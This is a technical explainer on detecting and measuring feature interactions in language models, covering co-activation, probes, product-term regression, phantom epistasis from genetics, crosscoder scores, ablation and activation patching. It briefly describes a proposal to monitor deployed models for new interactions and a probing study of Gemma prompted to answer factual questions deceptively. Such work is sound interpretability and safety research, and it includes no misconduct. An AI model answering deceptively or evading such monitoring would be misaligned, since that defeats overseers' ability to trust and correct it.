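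The choice between a reference and an average has also caused a dispute about how much interaction there is in proteins. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, argue that most studies overestimate epistasis, partly because analysis from a single reference turns measurement noise and local quirks into high-order interactions. Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, reply that most of the original studies used least-squares regression, which makes identical predictions with or without a reference and changes only the coefficients. In their example, an AND rule, coding the states as 0 and 1 gives an interaction coefficient of 1 and zero for all the others, while coding them as −1 and +1 gives 1/4 each for the intercept, both single effects and the interaction.

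Dupic and colleagues seem to be right about this, though they concede that noise is a real problem for anyone who computes contrasts by subtracting a few individual measurements. The equivalence fails when a regression penalises large coefficients, as the lasso does, because recoding the features changes the size of the coefficients. A researcher who runs a lasso on a model's features could therefore find different interactions just by changing the coding from 0/1 to −1/+1.

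Some models have a further ambiguity because their parameters can often change without affecting any prediction (Posfai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*). *GaugeFixer*, a paper on software for this problem, gives a minimal example. A function has the value 0 for the letter A and 2 for the letter B, and the model has an intercept plus a coefficient for each letter. The parameters (0, 0, 2) and (1, −1, 1) both fit exactly, so the effect of B has no definite size until someone fixes a convention.

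### Converting between references

Geneticists have a standard tool for moving between a fixed background and a population, the natural and orthogonal interactions (NOIA) model. Le Rouzic and Álvarez-Castro (2008), in *Estimation of Genetic Effects and Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, write it as

G = S·E,

where G lists the trait values of the genotypes, E lists the genetic effects, and the matrix S depends on the reference point. If the reference is one genotype, the effects are functional and don't depend on frequencies. If it is the population mean, they are statistical. The trait values are the same either way, so the effects for a new reference are

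E_new = S_new⁻¹·S_old·E_old.

The original NOIA model covers three genotypes per locus. *Two-Stage Genome-Wide Search for Epistasis* adapts it to inbred lines, which have only two and so resemble on/off features. For two independent on/off features, changing the reference from "both off" to the population mean gives

mean = f(0,0) + pa + qb + pqI,

average effect of the first feature = a + qI,

average effect of the second feature = b + pI,

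interaction = I.

These are the coefficients from the variance derivation. The single effects change because they now include part of the interaction, but I stays the same because there is no higher-order term to add to it. If a third feature is on independently with probability r, the pair's interaction becomes I + rJ, where J is the three-way contrast. For the two mutations in the PDZ domain, this is −0.70 + 1.67r, where r is the share of ligands with T-2F. The interaction is −0.53 at 10%, changes sign at about 42%, and reaches 0.80 at 90%.

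The choice of background can also change the sign of a single effect. *How To Perform Meaningful Estimates of Genetic Effects* applies NOIA to about 800 chickens from a cross between wild Red junglefowl and domestic White leghorns, with two interacting loci that affect growth. Relative to the population mean, each leghorn allele at one of the loci adds 4.47 grams on average. Relative to a pure junglefowl, it subtracts 10.33 grams, so replacing both copies lowers growth by about 20 grams. The second estimate has a standard deviation of 6.24 grams, so its sign is uncertain. Both estimates come from the same fitted trait values, and neither corrects the other. Which one a breeder needs depends on whether they start with the mixed flock or with pure junglefowl.

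*The long-term effects of genomic selection* uses NOIA to follow simulated populations over time. The functional effects of the existing loci stay fixed, but selection and drift change the allele frequencies, so the study recalculates the statistical effects in every generation. Similarly, when the users of a model with fixed weights change, the average effects and variance shares change even though each contrast at a given background stays the same.

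NOIA also assumes independent loci. If x and y are correlated, the term uv is generally correlated with u and v, and the variance no longer divides neatly into additive and interaction parts. *Orthogonal Decomposition of the Genetic Variance for Epistatic Traits Under Linkage Disequilibrium* (Álvarez-Castro and Crujeiras, 2019) extends the theory to correlated loci. But if the two features are never on together in the data, changing the reference cannot supply f(1,1).

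### Interaction as an excess over independence

Chris MacLeod, Jenny Nitishinskaya and Buck Shlegeris developed another approach, mostly while at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They start from what happens to the average output when two inputs are no longer drawn together. In *Generalized Wick Decompositions* (2023), they define the average interaction between X and Y as

K = E[f(X, Y)] with X and Y drawn together − E[f(X, Y)] with X and Y drawn separately.

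A researcher estimates the first term by averaging the output over ordinary inputs. For the second, the researcher takes the value of X from one randomly chosen input and the value of Y from another.

If f(x, y) = xy, then K = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], the covariance of X and Y. When X and Y are independent, K is zero even though the model multiplies them, which is a clear interaction.

For on/off features, K equals I times the covariance of x and y. For an AND pair in which each feature is on 1% of the time, K is 0 if the features are independent, 0.0099 if they always occur together, and −0.0001 if they never do. The model is the same in all three cases. K measures how much the features' tendency to occur together changes the average output, which depends partly on the model and partly on the data. A nonzero K implies an interaction, because K is always zero for an additive function, but K can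 also be zero when there is an interaction, as it is for the AND pair with independent features.

Covariance alone can reveal interactions fairly well in one field, the study of protein sequences. *The relation between alignment covariance and background-averaged epistasis* (2017) compares statistics from a set of functional protein sequences with background-averaged effects from laboratory measurements. For single and pairwise terms together, R² was 0.86. This works because the set leaves out sequences that don't function, so the frequency of a combination carries information about what the combination does. Text datasets usually have no such filter, since sentences aren't left out when the model under study gives them a low output.

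MacLeod and colleagues also define an interaction for individual inputs, the generalized Wick product:

ω(x, y) = f(x, y) − E[f(x, Y)] − E[f(X, y)] + 2E[f(X, Y)], drawn separately − E[f(X, Y)], drawn together.

The interaction term for one input is the output minus the average output and the separate effects of x and y. Each separate effect is measured with the other feature at a typical value. For on/off features, the term equals I[(x − p)(y − q) − Cov(x, y)]. If the features are independent and both are on, this is I(1−p)(1−q), the same as Fisher's deviation in the previous section. The term is therefore nonzero for independent features that the model multiplies, as long as neither is always on.

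Although ω describes one input, it depends on the rest of the data. For an AND pair with both features on, ω is 0.98 if each feature is on 1% of the time and 0.01 if each is on 90% of the time, because an additive fit predicts the output well when both features are usually on. MacLeod and colleagues prove that ω always averages zero over the distribution that defines it, so averaging the raw values across a dataset gives no information about the interaction. Averaging the squares does, and for independent features the result is p(1−p)q(1−q)I², which is again the interaction variance.

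In a companion post, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris suggest, without giving an experiment, using these quantities to monitor a model after its release. Developers would measure interactions on thoroughly supervised data and then look for new ones in deployment. These might mean that the model is behaving in a qualitatively different way. However, K can rise simply because two features occur together more often, with no change in how the model combines them. Comparing contrasts at matched backgrounds would help to separate these two explanations.

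### Which background to choose

Suppose a model outputs 1 when at least two of three features, x, y and z, are on, and 0 otherwise. The model computes x AND y when z is off, so the contrast for x and y is 1, and x OR y when z is on, so the contrast is −1. If z is on with probability r, the average contrast is 1 − 2r. The table gives the result for four backgrounds, with invented frequencies for the training and deployment data.

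| Background | How often z is on | Average contrast of x and y | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input with z off | Never | 1 | Do x and y interact on this input? |
| Training distribution | 1% | 0.98 | How do they interact on the kind of data the model learned from? |
| Uniform subsets | 50% | 0 | How do they interact on average if every combination counts equally? |
| Deployment distribution | 90% | −0.8 | How do they interact where people use the model? |

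A single input is the right background for explaining a particular output, such as a spam filter blocking a certain message. It requires the fewest assumptions, though the researcher still has to decide what value counts as "off" for each feature. The result may not hold for other messages.

The training distribution is suitable for summarising a model's typical behaviour but not for finding rare failures, because it gives rare combinations little weight. If the measure is a share of variance, it can also understate interactions, a problem Hill and colleagues described in genetics, where interacting genes can produce mostly additive variance. The researcher must also choose whether to draw z from all the data or only from inputs in which x and y have the values of interest. Users of Shapley methods make the same choice between marginal and conditional value functions.

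Uniform subsets do not depend on how common the features are, so researchers with different datasets can compare their results. But most of these subsets leave the model in a state far from its normal operation. If each of 16 active latents is kept or removed with equal probability, only about 0.2% of subsets keep at least 14 of them. The average then mostly describes a model that has lost about half of its active latents, much as an average over all variants of a protein would mostly describe proteins that don't work.

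For safety, the deployment distribution is often the most relevant, but developers rarely know it in advance and it keeps changing. They can record the contrast separately for each kind of background instead of storing only an average. In the example, the two contrasts of 1 and −1 are enough to calculate the average for any value of r. Separate records also keep developers from mistaking the average of zero in the uniform row for no interaction, when x and y interact in every background. The method works only for backgrounds that the developers have sampled. If z was never on in their tests, they would have recorded a contrast of 1 and would expect the same in deployment.

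## Finding candidate interactions without intervening

A researcher who suspects that two features interact can measure their interaction contrast with four runs of the model. Choosing which pairs to test is harder, because an SAE with 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs. Passive methods search for candidate pairs using records of the model's ordinary activity, and sometimes its weights.

| Method | What the researcher calculates | Question it answers | Cost |
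|---|---|---|---|
| Co-activation | How often two features are on together, compared with chance | Do they occur together? | One pass over the data for all pairs |
| Probe for a conjunction | How well a probe can tell from the activations that both features are on | None of the three directly: it shows that the information is present | One trained probe per pair |
| Product-term regression | The weight on the features' product in a fit of the output | Does their combination account for variation in the output on the data? | One pass over the data, then a small fit per pair |
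| Score from weights and activations | How strongly both features feed the same part of the network | Could the model be combining them on this data? | One pass over the data, plus access to the weights |

### Counting co-activation

To measure co-activation, the researcher chooses a threshold above which a feature counts as on, runs the model on a large sample of text and counts the tokens on which both features are on. If the features are on independently with probabilities p and q, the expected count in n tokens is npq. For example, two independent features that are each on for 1% of tokens should both be on for about 100 tokens in a million. If the actual count is 2,000, they occur together 20 times as often as expected by chance.

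Counting co-activations takes little compute because few latents are active at once. If 100 are active at a given token, the program updates only 4,950 pairs, however many latents the SAE has. For rare features, chance may predict only about one co-activation in the whole sample, so a count of zero doesn't show that two features tend not to occur together.

Two features can also coincide more often than chance because something else affects both. Suppose half of a text sample consists of recipes. In the recipes, each feature is on 10% of the time, independently of the other, and in the rest of the sample neither is ever on. Over the whole sample, each feature is on 5% of the time and both are on together 0.5% of the time, twice the 0.25% expected by chance. Counting co-occurrences separately in recipes and in other text removes the excess, but the researcher has to think of making that split.

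Geneticists have tried to infer interactions from the same kind of count. If a combination of alleles harms survival, fewer living individuals should carry it. Ackermann and Beyer (2012), in *Systematic Detection of Epistatic Interactions Based on Allele Pair Frequencies*, looked for such combinations in the DNA of parents and their children, without measuring any trait. Phillips considers linkage disequilibrium (correlation between gene variants in a population) a weak sign of epistasis, because other causes usually have larger effects. One such cause is admixture, the mixing of populations with different ancestry, which works like the recipes in the example.

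The inference is even weaker for a language model, because no comparable selection shapes the text it processes. However, if two on/off features are never active together in a sample, their interaction cannot have affected the model's output on that sample.

### Probing for a conjunction

A researcher can also label each token by whether both features are on and train a linear probe to predict the label from a layer's activations. High accuracy does not necessarily show that the model has computed "first AND second".

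Suppose a layer represents two features along separate directions, so that a probe can read off x and y, each 0 or 1. A probe that adds them and outputs "both" when the sum exceeds 1.5 is always right, even though the layer has computed nothing about the pair. If later layers only add the two features' effects, the interaction contrast is zero. Sam Marks notes more generally in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* that a model automatically represents ANDs of arbitrary features in this linear sense.

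A stricter test requires the probe to output the value of the conjunction, 1 or 0, not just fall on the correct side of a threshold. The variance shares in the previous section imply that the best weighted sum of x and y explains only 2% of the variance in AND when each feature is on 1% of the time. A linear readout that does much better must be using something in the layer beyond the two separate features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) similarly requires the readout to be within a small error ε of the correct value. Under the looser standard, the gap between "yes" and "no" can be arbitrarily small, and may be too small for any later layer to use.

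XOR is harder because no threshold on x + y can separate it. But a network can make XOR decodable as a by-product of computing something else. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), a toy network built to compute ANDs also allowed a linear readout of XOR. That readout needed weights of up to 13.3, compared with 4 for one of the original features. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights would therefore tend to find the original feature first.

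An early concern about probes was that a probe might learn the task by itself. A probe for parts of speech, for example, can memorise which words are nouns. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that control tasks test for this by giving each word type a random label, so that only memorisation can succeed. If the probe does almost as well on the random labels, its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about what the activations encode. Probes for rare conjunctions are especially prone to this problem because they have few examples to learn from. In GPT-2 small, an activation has 768 numbers, so if two features coincide on only 100 tokens, a probe has more weights than examples of the conjunction.

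A probe can pass this control and still detect a property that the model does not use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives two reasons. The probe may rely on a correlated property, such as word frequency instead of part of speech, or later layers may never use the property. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing to test whether a model uses a property. They identified the direction that a probe relied on, removed it from the activations and measured how the model's performance changed. How well a property could be decoded did not reliably indicate how much the task depended on it. The removal step is an intervention, and it must remove all of the property while leaving unrelated information intact.

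Recent comparisons have found mismatches between probe accuracy and causal effect in both directions. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts objects in an image. In its middle layers, copying the activation of one object from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though probes recovered the count poorly from such activations. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate but copying the activations had no effect, so a search based on probes would have picked the wrong layer. These patterns held across 20 pairs of images.

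Language models show a similar gap. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They ranked SAE latents by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. The top 100 of each ranking shared 12 latents. Ablating latents that ranked highly in both changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for latents that only the probe ranked highly and 1% for random ones. When they chose the latents on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12%, 8.5% and 1%. The shared latents had a smaller advantage in this test, and some advantage was expected because Tiwari and colleagues had used gradients to select them.

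The gap between decoding and control also depends on the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether researchers could decode relations such as a concept's parent category, and whether the decoded directions controlled the model's word predictions. Two Llama models scored fairly well on both tests, while Qwen3 14B often had reasonable decoding accuracy but weak control.

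All of these studies examine single properties. The same doubts apply to conjunctions, which pose another problem because an AND can be decoded whenever both of its parts can.

### Regressing the output on a product

Regression brings in the model's output. The researcher records the output f, perhaps the logit of a particular word, and fits

f = β₀ + β₁x + β₂y + β₁₂xy + error.

If x and y are on/off features, β₁₂ equals the average output on tokens with both on, minus the average with only x on, minus the average with only y on, plus the average with neither on. This has the same form as the interaction contrast, but the four groups of tokens may also differ in other ways. The weight β₁₂ equals the average contrast only if the other influences on the output don't depend on which group a token is in.

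The calculation uses only counts and averages, so a program can run it for many pairs, but its precision depends mainly on the size of the smallest group. If 100 tokens have both features on and the output varies by about 1 logit for other reasons, the standard error of β₁₂ is about 0.1. A researcher who tests all 134 million pairs and wants at most a 5% chance of any false positive needs an estimate more than six standard errors from zero, or about 0.6 logits here. Weaker interactions between rare features will go unnoticed unless the researcher collects more data. More data won't remove the bias that arises if the four groups differ in some other way.

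### Phantom epistasis

Human geneticists learned this from a result that they later retracted. In 2014 Gibran Hemani, Joseph Powell and colleagues reported in *Nature* that many pairs of common gene variants interact to influence gene expression, or how active genes are. Their data covered 528,509 single-letter DNA variants and the expression of 7,339 genes in the blood of 846 people. Testing every pair of variants against every gene takes about 10¹⁵ tests, and 501 interactions passed a very strict threshold. In two other datasets totaling 2,131 people, 30 of the 501 passed again after a correction for the number of tests.

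Their DNA chips had measured only a sample of the variants in the genome. Such chips rely on linkage disequilibrium, the tendency of people to inherit certain variants together, which lets a measured variant stand in for an unmeasured neighbour. Wood, Tuke and colleagues (2014), in *Another explanation for apparent epistasis*, sequenced the whole genomes of 450 people. They found many of the same interactions, but a single third variant could fully explain each one. Two measured variants can jointly predict an unmeasured variant better than the sum of their separate effects does, so the product term picks up the unmeasured variant's additive effect.

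Hemani and colleagues replied that this could not explain most of their results. In a typical pair, one variant was near the gene it affected and the other was on a different chromosome, so it would not be inherited with the same hidden variant. But when they added more precisely located single variants to their own analysis, the interactions shrank there too.

Hemani, Powell and colleagues (2021) showed in *Phantom epistasis between unlinked loci* that a single poorly measured variant with a large effect can make the standard test detect far too many interactions with variants on other chromosomes. This happens because the unexplained part of the variant's effect leaves errors that do not follow the distribution the test assumes. Adjusting for the hidden variant helps but may not fully correct the problem, because researchers measure it with error and its effect may differ between people.

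The original paper's retraction appeared alongside this analysis in August 2021. In Hemani, Shakhbazov and colleagues (2021), *Retraction Note*, 13 of the 14 authors agreed to retract, while Greg Gibson accepted the new interpretation but opposed the retraction. According to Retraction Watch's *Authors — except one — retract 2014 Nature paper on genetics* (2021), he argued that the retraction was unnecessary and would discourage scientists from correcting their own work. Powell said the group had first sent *Nature* a short note about the problem in October 2015.

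The re-analysis doesn't show that all 501 interactions were false. In its simulations, false interactions seldom passed the strict replication test, and their signs agreed between datasets no more often than chance. The original interactions had passed more often, and their signs had agreed more often. Another study of gene expression, *Genetic interactions affecting human gene expression identified by variance association mapping*, started with 131 replicated interactions and found that 57 remained significant after adjusting for single variants from sequenced genomes. Some of the 57 may be real, although false interactions could also remain significant if the adjustment was imperfect.

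The simplest version of the problem is a bias in the product term. De los Campos, Sorensen and Toro (2019), in *Imperfect Linkage Disequilibrium Generates Phantom Epistasis (& Perils of Big Data)*, used real human genotypes to simulate a trait with one additive cause, then left that cause out of the regression. At a significance level of 5%, the test found an interaction between two neighbours of the cause, neither of which affected the trait, in up to 28% of runs. The 28% rate occurred with the largest sample, 250,000 people, and only a weak correlation between the two neighbours (an R² of about 0.1). The cause explained just 1% of the variance in the trait.

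When they moved one of the two variants to another chromosome, the false positives fell back to about 5%. The hidden causes in the 2021 re-analysis had much larger effects, which would explain why its result seems to contradict this one. Hemani and colleagues themselves expect the problem to be small when no single variant has a large effect, as is usual for complex traits.

Ignatieva and Ferreira (2025), in *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies*, describe the same problem as the first section's example of a third feature. If the people who carry a hidden variant are exactly those who carry both measured variants, no statistical test can distinguish the hidden variant from the product of the measured ones. Ignatieva and Ferreira re-examined 12 of the 2014 pairs in which both variants were on the same chromosome. They could not rule out phantom epistasis for any of the 12, because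 a hidden variant with an effect of about 0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations could have produced a false interaction.

### A feature missing from the dictionary

Researchers call an SAE's set of latents its dictionary. A feature that affects the output but is missing from the dictionary can play the same role as the unmeasured variant.

Suppose the model represents "this text is about baking" and the SAE has no latent for it. This missing feature raises the logit of "cake" by b. The dictionary does have latents for "flour" and "oven", neither of which affects that logit. Let h(x, y) be the share of tokens with the baking feature on, among tokens where flour and oven are in states x and y. If nothing else that affects the logit varies with flour and oven, the regression gives

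β₁₂ = b[h(1,1) − h(1,0) − h(0,1) + h(0,0)].

The false interaction equals the missing feature's effect, b, times the interaction contrast of how often that feature is on. If it is on for 90% of tokens with both flour and oven, 30% with flour alone, 20% with oven alone and 1% with neither, the contrast is 0.90 − 0.30 − 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.41. With b equal to 2 logits, the regression estimates an interaction of 0.82 logits between flour and oven, even though neither affects the output.

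There is no bias when the bracket in the formula is zero, and De los Campos and colleagues list three situations where this happens. The missing feature may be unrelated to both latents, it may be related to one latent while the other is independent of both, or it may be an exact sum of the two latents' contributions. A researcher can't check which situation applies without knowing the missing feature. The bracket can also be negative, for example if the missing feature is on mainly when exactly one of the latents is on.

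The regression could plausibly be missing relevant features. The SAE that Tiwari and colleagues used had a normalised reconstruction error of 0.21, so its latents left a sizeable part of the activations unexplained. A researcher can add other latents or the document's topic to the regression and see whether β₁₂ shrinks. If it does, the apparent interaction was at least partly due to something else. A missing feature could still be responsible if β₁₂ doesn't shrink, because the added variables may omit that feature or measure it badly.

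Larger samples make a false interaction look more convincing, because the standard error shrinks while the bias stays the same. Genetic studies rarely include more than a few hundred thousand people, but a model can be run on a billion tokens. At that size even a tiny bias in a common pair of features will be statistically significant, so significance alone is weak evidence of an interaction.

### Scores from weights and activations

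A researcher with access to the model's weights can calculate how strongly one feature feeds into another part of the network. Virtual weights describe these direct connections by combining the weights along a path, for example from an input token to the logit of the next word.

Some large virtual weights connect things that never occur together. Anthropic researchers give an example in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. In their one-layer model, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Virtual weights can be large for no useful reason because the model squeezes many connections through a small number of dimensions. In earlier work the researchers multiplied virtual weights by measures of co-activation, which gives less weight to connections that rarely matter on real text.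 (The size of a virtual weight alone is only weakly related to whether it helps the model.)

However, a virtual weight measures the effect of one feature on another, and this effect can be strong even if features combine purely additively. Two features can interact only where both feed into the same nonlinear operation. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives a score for such interactions inside the feed-forward layers, where each neuron applies a nonlinear function to the sum of its inputs. A crosscoder is similar to an SAE but uses one set of latents to reconstruct the activations of several layers.

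The score comes from an attempt to prove that a model has a low loss without running it on every example. The proof replaces the model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction and bounds the error this can cause at each layer. Part of the error comes from treating the layer as a sum of functions that each depend on a single latent. This part would be zero if features didn't interact.

To keep the proof short, the method assigns each neuron to its dominant latent, the one that contributes most to its input on that token, and ignores the other latents. The resulting error can't be larger than the inputs it ignored, multiplied by the size of the neuron's output weights. For a dominant latent i and another latent j at neuron k, the score is therefore

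score(i, j) = cₖ · |uⱼmⱼₖ|,

where uⱼ is the activation of latent j, mⱼₖ is the input that it gives neuron k per unit of activation, and cₖ is the size of the neuron's output weights divided by a constant.

The score is an upper bound on the interaction at that neuron and can be far above the real value, so a high score shows only that the two latents might interact there. Take a neuron that outputs its total input when this is positive and zero otherwise, and let latents i and j contribute 3 and 1. If nothing else contributes, the outputs are 4 with both on, 3 with only i on, 1 with only j on, and 0 with neither, so the contrast is 0. If a constant of −3 is added to the input, the output is 1 with both on and 0 otherwise, which is an AND with a contrast of 1. The score is the same in both cases.

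The score also ignores pairs in which neither latent is dominant. These pairs could matter a lot, since the dominant latent supplied only about 30% of a neuron's input on average in an ordinary crosscoder. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised this share to 80% but increased reconstruction loss by 20%.

The main experiments used a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories and a crosscoder with 1,536 latents. The researchers calculated the score on 10,000 tokens and averaged each pair's nonzero values. This average measures how strongly two features interact when their score is not zero, but not how often that happens, so a pair with a nonzero score on only one token could rank near the top. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of latents, whereas it grows exponentially for an exact calculation of the Shapley–Taylor index, which compares many subsets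 of features.

Grouping the latents by their scores in one layer produced 73 clusters. To test whether these made sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o descriptions of up to five latents from a cluster and asked it which of five further descriptions belonged to the same cluster. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Clusters of features that only occur in similar text could also pass this test, so the result is better evidence that the clusters have a theme than that their members interact. The highest-scoring pairs were at least more varied than the pairs with the most similar directions, which were mostly near-duplicates.

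The score does not yet cover attention or layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations. Two features that interact only through these would score zero.

### Selective features with partial effects

The methods so far start from two features that the researcher already has, but sometimes a single latent appears to represent a combination by itself. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found latents in GPT-2 small that respond to a conjunction of a name and a role. The study used sentences like the one about Mary and John in the first section, where the right answer is the recipient's name. For each of 16 names, an SAE had at least one latent that was strongly active when that person was the recipient (30 to 52 units on average) and only weakly active when the same person was the giver (0 to 7).

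By the standards of observation this is about as clear as a result can be, and Munigety then tested it by ablation. Removing one latent lowered the margin of the correct name over the wrong one by an average of 0.67 logits in sentences where its name was the answer, from about 3.8, and had almost no effect in other sentences. So the model does use these latents, but most of the margin comes from somewhere else. With the fifteen most selective latents removed at once, it still preferred the correct name in 98.4% of sentences. (This is less surprising than it sounds, because each sentence has only one correct name and the latents for other names hardly matter to it.)

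Across the ten latents that Munigety examined most closely, the more selective ones tended to have smaller effects when ablated (correlation −0.56). The two most selective, for Sid and Eve, had the two smallest effects. With only ten latents, a correlation of this size could easily be chance, so the study doesn't establish that selective features matter less, but it does give a reason not to rank candidates by selectivity alone.

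The latents' activity was also more stable than their effects when Munigety reworded the sentences. The latents still perfectly separated sentences in which their name was the answer from sentences without that name, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. A latent can thus remain a reliable detector of a combination while having less effect on the model's output.

### Choosing which pairs to test

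Passive methods work well for narrowing down the search. A researcher can record activations once and reuse them for millions of pairs, whereas testing by joint ablation needs at least one more run of the model for every pair. The records also contain only states that the model reached without intervention, so the researcher does not have to decide what "off" should mean or worry that an artificial combination of activations has disrupted the later layers. Passive methods directly measure what happens in a given body of text, such as which features coincide or which combinations predict a certain output.

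The shortlist depends on how the researcher ranks the pairs. Ranking by co-activation favours pairs that share a topic, and discards pairs that are rare in the sample but may be common after release. Ranking by the significance of β₁₂ favours common features, and also pairs near a missing feature with a large effect. Hemani and colleagues warn of this last problem in genetics, where a broad search with a strict threshold tends to select the places where the test is most inflated. Adding some randomly chosen pairs to the shortlist lets the researcher check whether the ranking does better than chance, and estimate how many interactions it has missed.

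## Testing interactions by ablation and activation patching

A researcher with a shortlist of candidate pairs can test each one by running the model with the two features in every combination of on and off. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to define "off", choose which run to start from, and tell whether the altered model still works in its usual way.

### The four-run test

The researcher chooses inputs that activate both features and a score for the output, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. The test has five steps for each input.

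1. Run the model unaltered and record the score, f(1,1).
2. Ablate only the first feature and record f(0,1).
3. Ablate only the second feature and record f(1,0).
4. Ablate both and record f(0,0).
5. Calculate I = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

The researcher repeats this on many inputs and averages the contrasts. Each input is a different background, so positive and negative contrasts may cancel in the average, and the individual values are worth keeping too.

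Each feature needs the same "off" value in the joint run as in its single run. Otherwise, I includes both the interaction and the effect of changing that value. When Gong and colleagues replace the outputs of attention heads with random values, they draw each value once and reuse it in every run.

Testing every pair among n features takes 1 + n + n(n−1)/2 runs per input, since pairs can share the intact run and the single ablations. That is 10,441 runs for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, which is practical, but about 134 million for an SAE with 16,384 latents.

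### Choosing the replacement value

| Type of ablation | What replaces the feature's activity |
|---|---|
| Zero | Zero |
| Mean | Its average over a dataset |
| Resample | Its value on another input, chosen at random |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage on average |

An SAE latent is usually zero, so zero is a natural choice of "off", but an attention head almost never outputs exactly zero. The mean can also be unnatural. A neuron that outputs 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the other half has a mean of 5, which it never outputs. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) prefers values from another input for this reason.

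*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing adds misleading information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or conflict with the rest of its activations. A measure of importance should capture only deletion, and optimal ablation comes closest to this. No other replacement that ignores the input does less damage on average, because the average damage from a random replacement is an average over constants, and none of them does less damage than the best constant, which optimal ablation uses.

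Li and Janson compared the methods on sentences like the one about Mary and John. For the median component of GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. By their reasoning, any damage beyond that of optimal ablation is spoofing, so spoofing would account for most of the damage the older methods measure.

Optimal ablation complicates the four-run test because the best constants for ablating two features separately may not be the best pair for ablating both. Finding new constants for the joint run changes the "off" states between runs, but keeping the old ones may introduce spoofing that is absent from the single runs.

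The choice of replacement value can reverse the result of an ablation. In one test on the language model Gemma-2-2B, zero-ablating an attention head reduced the activity of an SAE latent for repeated words by 57%, while mean-ablating the same head increased it by 7%. Zero ablation alone would have made the head look like the main source of the latent's activity. The test covered one layer of one model, and the two methods sometimes agreed. Ablating a different head reduced another latent's activity by about 30% under both.

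### Patching in both directions

Activation patching replaces activations with those from a run on a prompt the researcher chooses. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Swapping activations between these two runs affects the parts of the model that process the landmark, while parts that respond only to the language of the prompt get much the same input as before.

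The clean run shows the behaviour of interest, and the corrupted run doesn't. A researcher can corrupt one part of the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks, or restore one part of the corrupted run to see whether it returns. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first noising and the second denoising, and warn that the two are not symmetric. The table shows why for a model with two parts that are both on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run.

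| Rule | Loss from corrupting one part of the clean run | Gain from restoring one part of the corrupted run | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | −1 |

When a behaviour depends on an AND of two parts, corrupting either part breaks it, so corrupting one part at a time finds both. Restoring one part has no effect while the other is still corrupted. When the behaviour depends on an OR, corrupting one part has no effect because the other is enough, but if both are corrupted, restoring either one brings the behaviour back.

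The loss from corrupting the first part is f(1,1) − f(0,1), and the gain from restoring it is f(1,0) − f(0,0). The loss minus the gain is I, so a researcher who patches in both directions has already done the four runs needed to compute I.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) applies this identity to a single component and the rest of the model. A transformer always has routes around a component, because each layer adds its output to a running total (the residual stream) that later layers take as input. Patching one head leaves these routes unchanged, so the difference between the two directions measures how the head interacts with everything that bypasses it.

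In GPT-2 small, restoring one of the three primary name-writing heads in the corrupted run raises the margin of the right name over the wrong one by 2.58 logits, more than restoring any other head. Corrupting the same head in the clean run lowers the margin by only 0.29. The contrast between the two effects is −2.28, and the head ranks 1st by restoration but 12th by corruption. Heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. Restoring one of them barely changes the margin, because the rest of the corrupted run has no repeated name, but corrupting one in the clean run lowers it.

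How much the directions disagree depends on the prompts. For a subject–verb agreement task in which the clean and corrupted prompts differ by one word, the two rankings of heads in GPT-2 small had a correlation of 0.996. For the name task in GPT-2 medium, with all the names replaced, the correlation was 0.15. Researchers also test interpretability methods on models compiled from simple programs, but these may also be too easy a test, because in 99 of 129 of these models no component had a measurable interaction with its bypass.

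To find out which components interact, researchers have to patch two at the same time, because a contrast between one component and the rest of the model doesn't identify its partner. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this for the heads that detect the repeated name and the later heads that use this information. In all 36 pairs, patching both heads did less damage than the sum of the damage from patching each alone, as in an AND. But these heads form a chain, so the later head gets little useful input once the earlier one is patched. An AND-like contrast therefore doesn't show that a third component combines two separate signals.

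### Why first-order gradients miss the interaction

Patching every component takes many runs, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. Suppose an intervention changes two activations by δ₁ and δ₂. To second order, the change in the output is

f₁δ₁ + f₂δ₂ + ½f₁₁δ₁² + ½f₂₂δ₂² + f₁₂δ₁δ₂,

where subscripts mark derivatives with respect to the first and second activation. Each of the first four terms also appears in the effect of one of the single changes, so all four cancel in the interaction contrast, leaving f₁₂δ₁δ₂. A first-order estimate stops after f₁δ₁ + f₂δ₂. It always predicts that the joint effect is the sum of the single effects, so its estimate of the interaction is zero whatever the model does.

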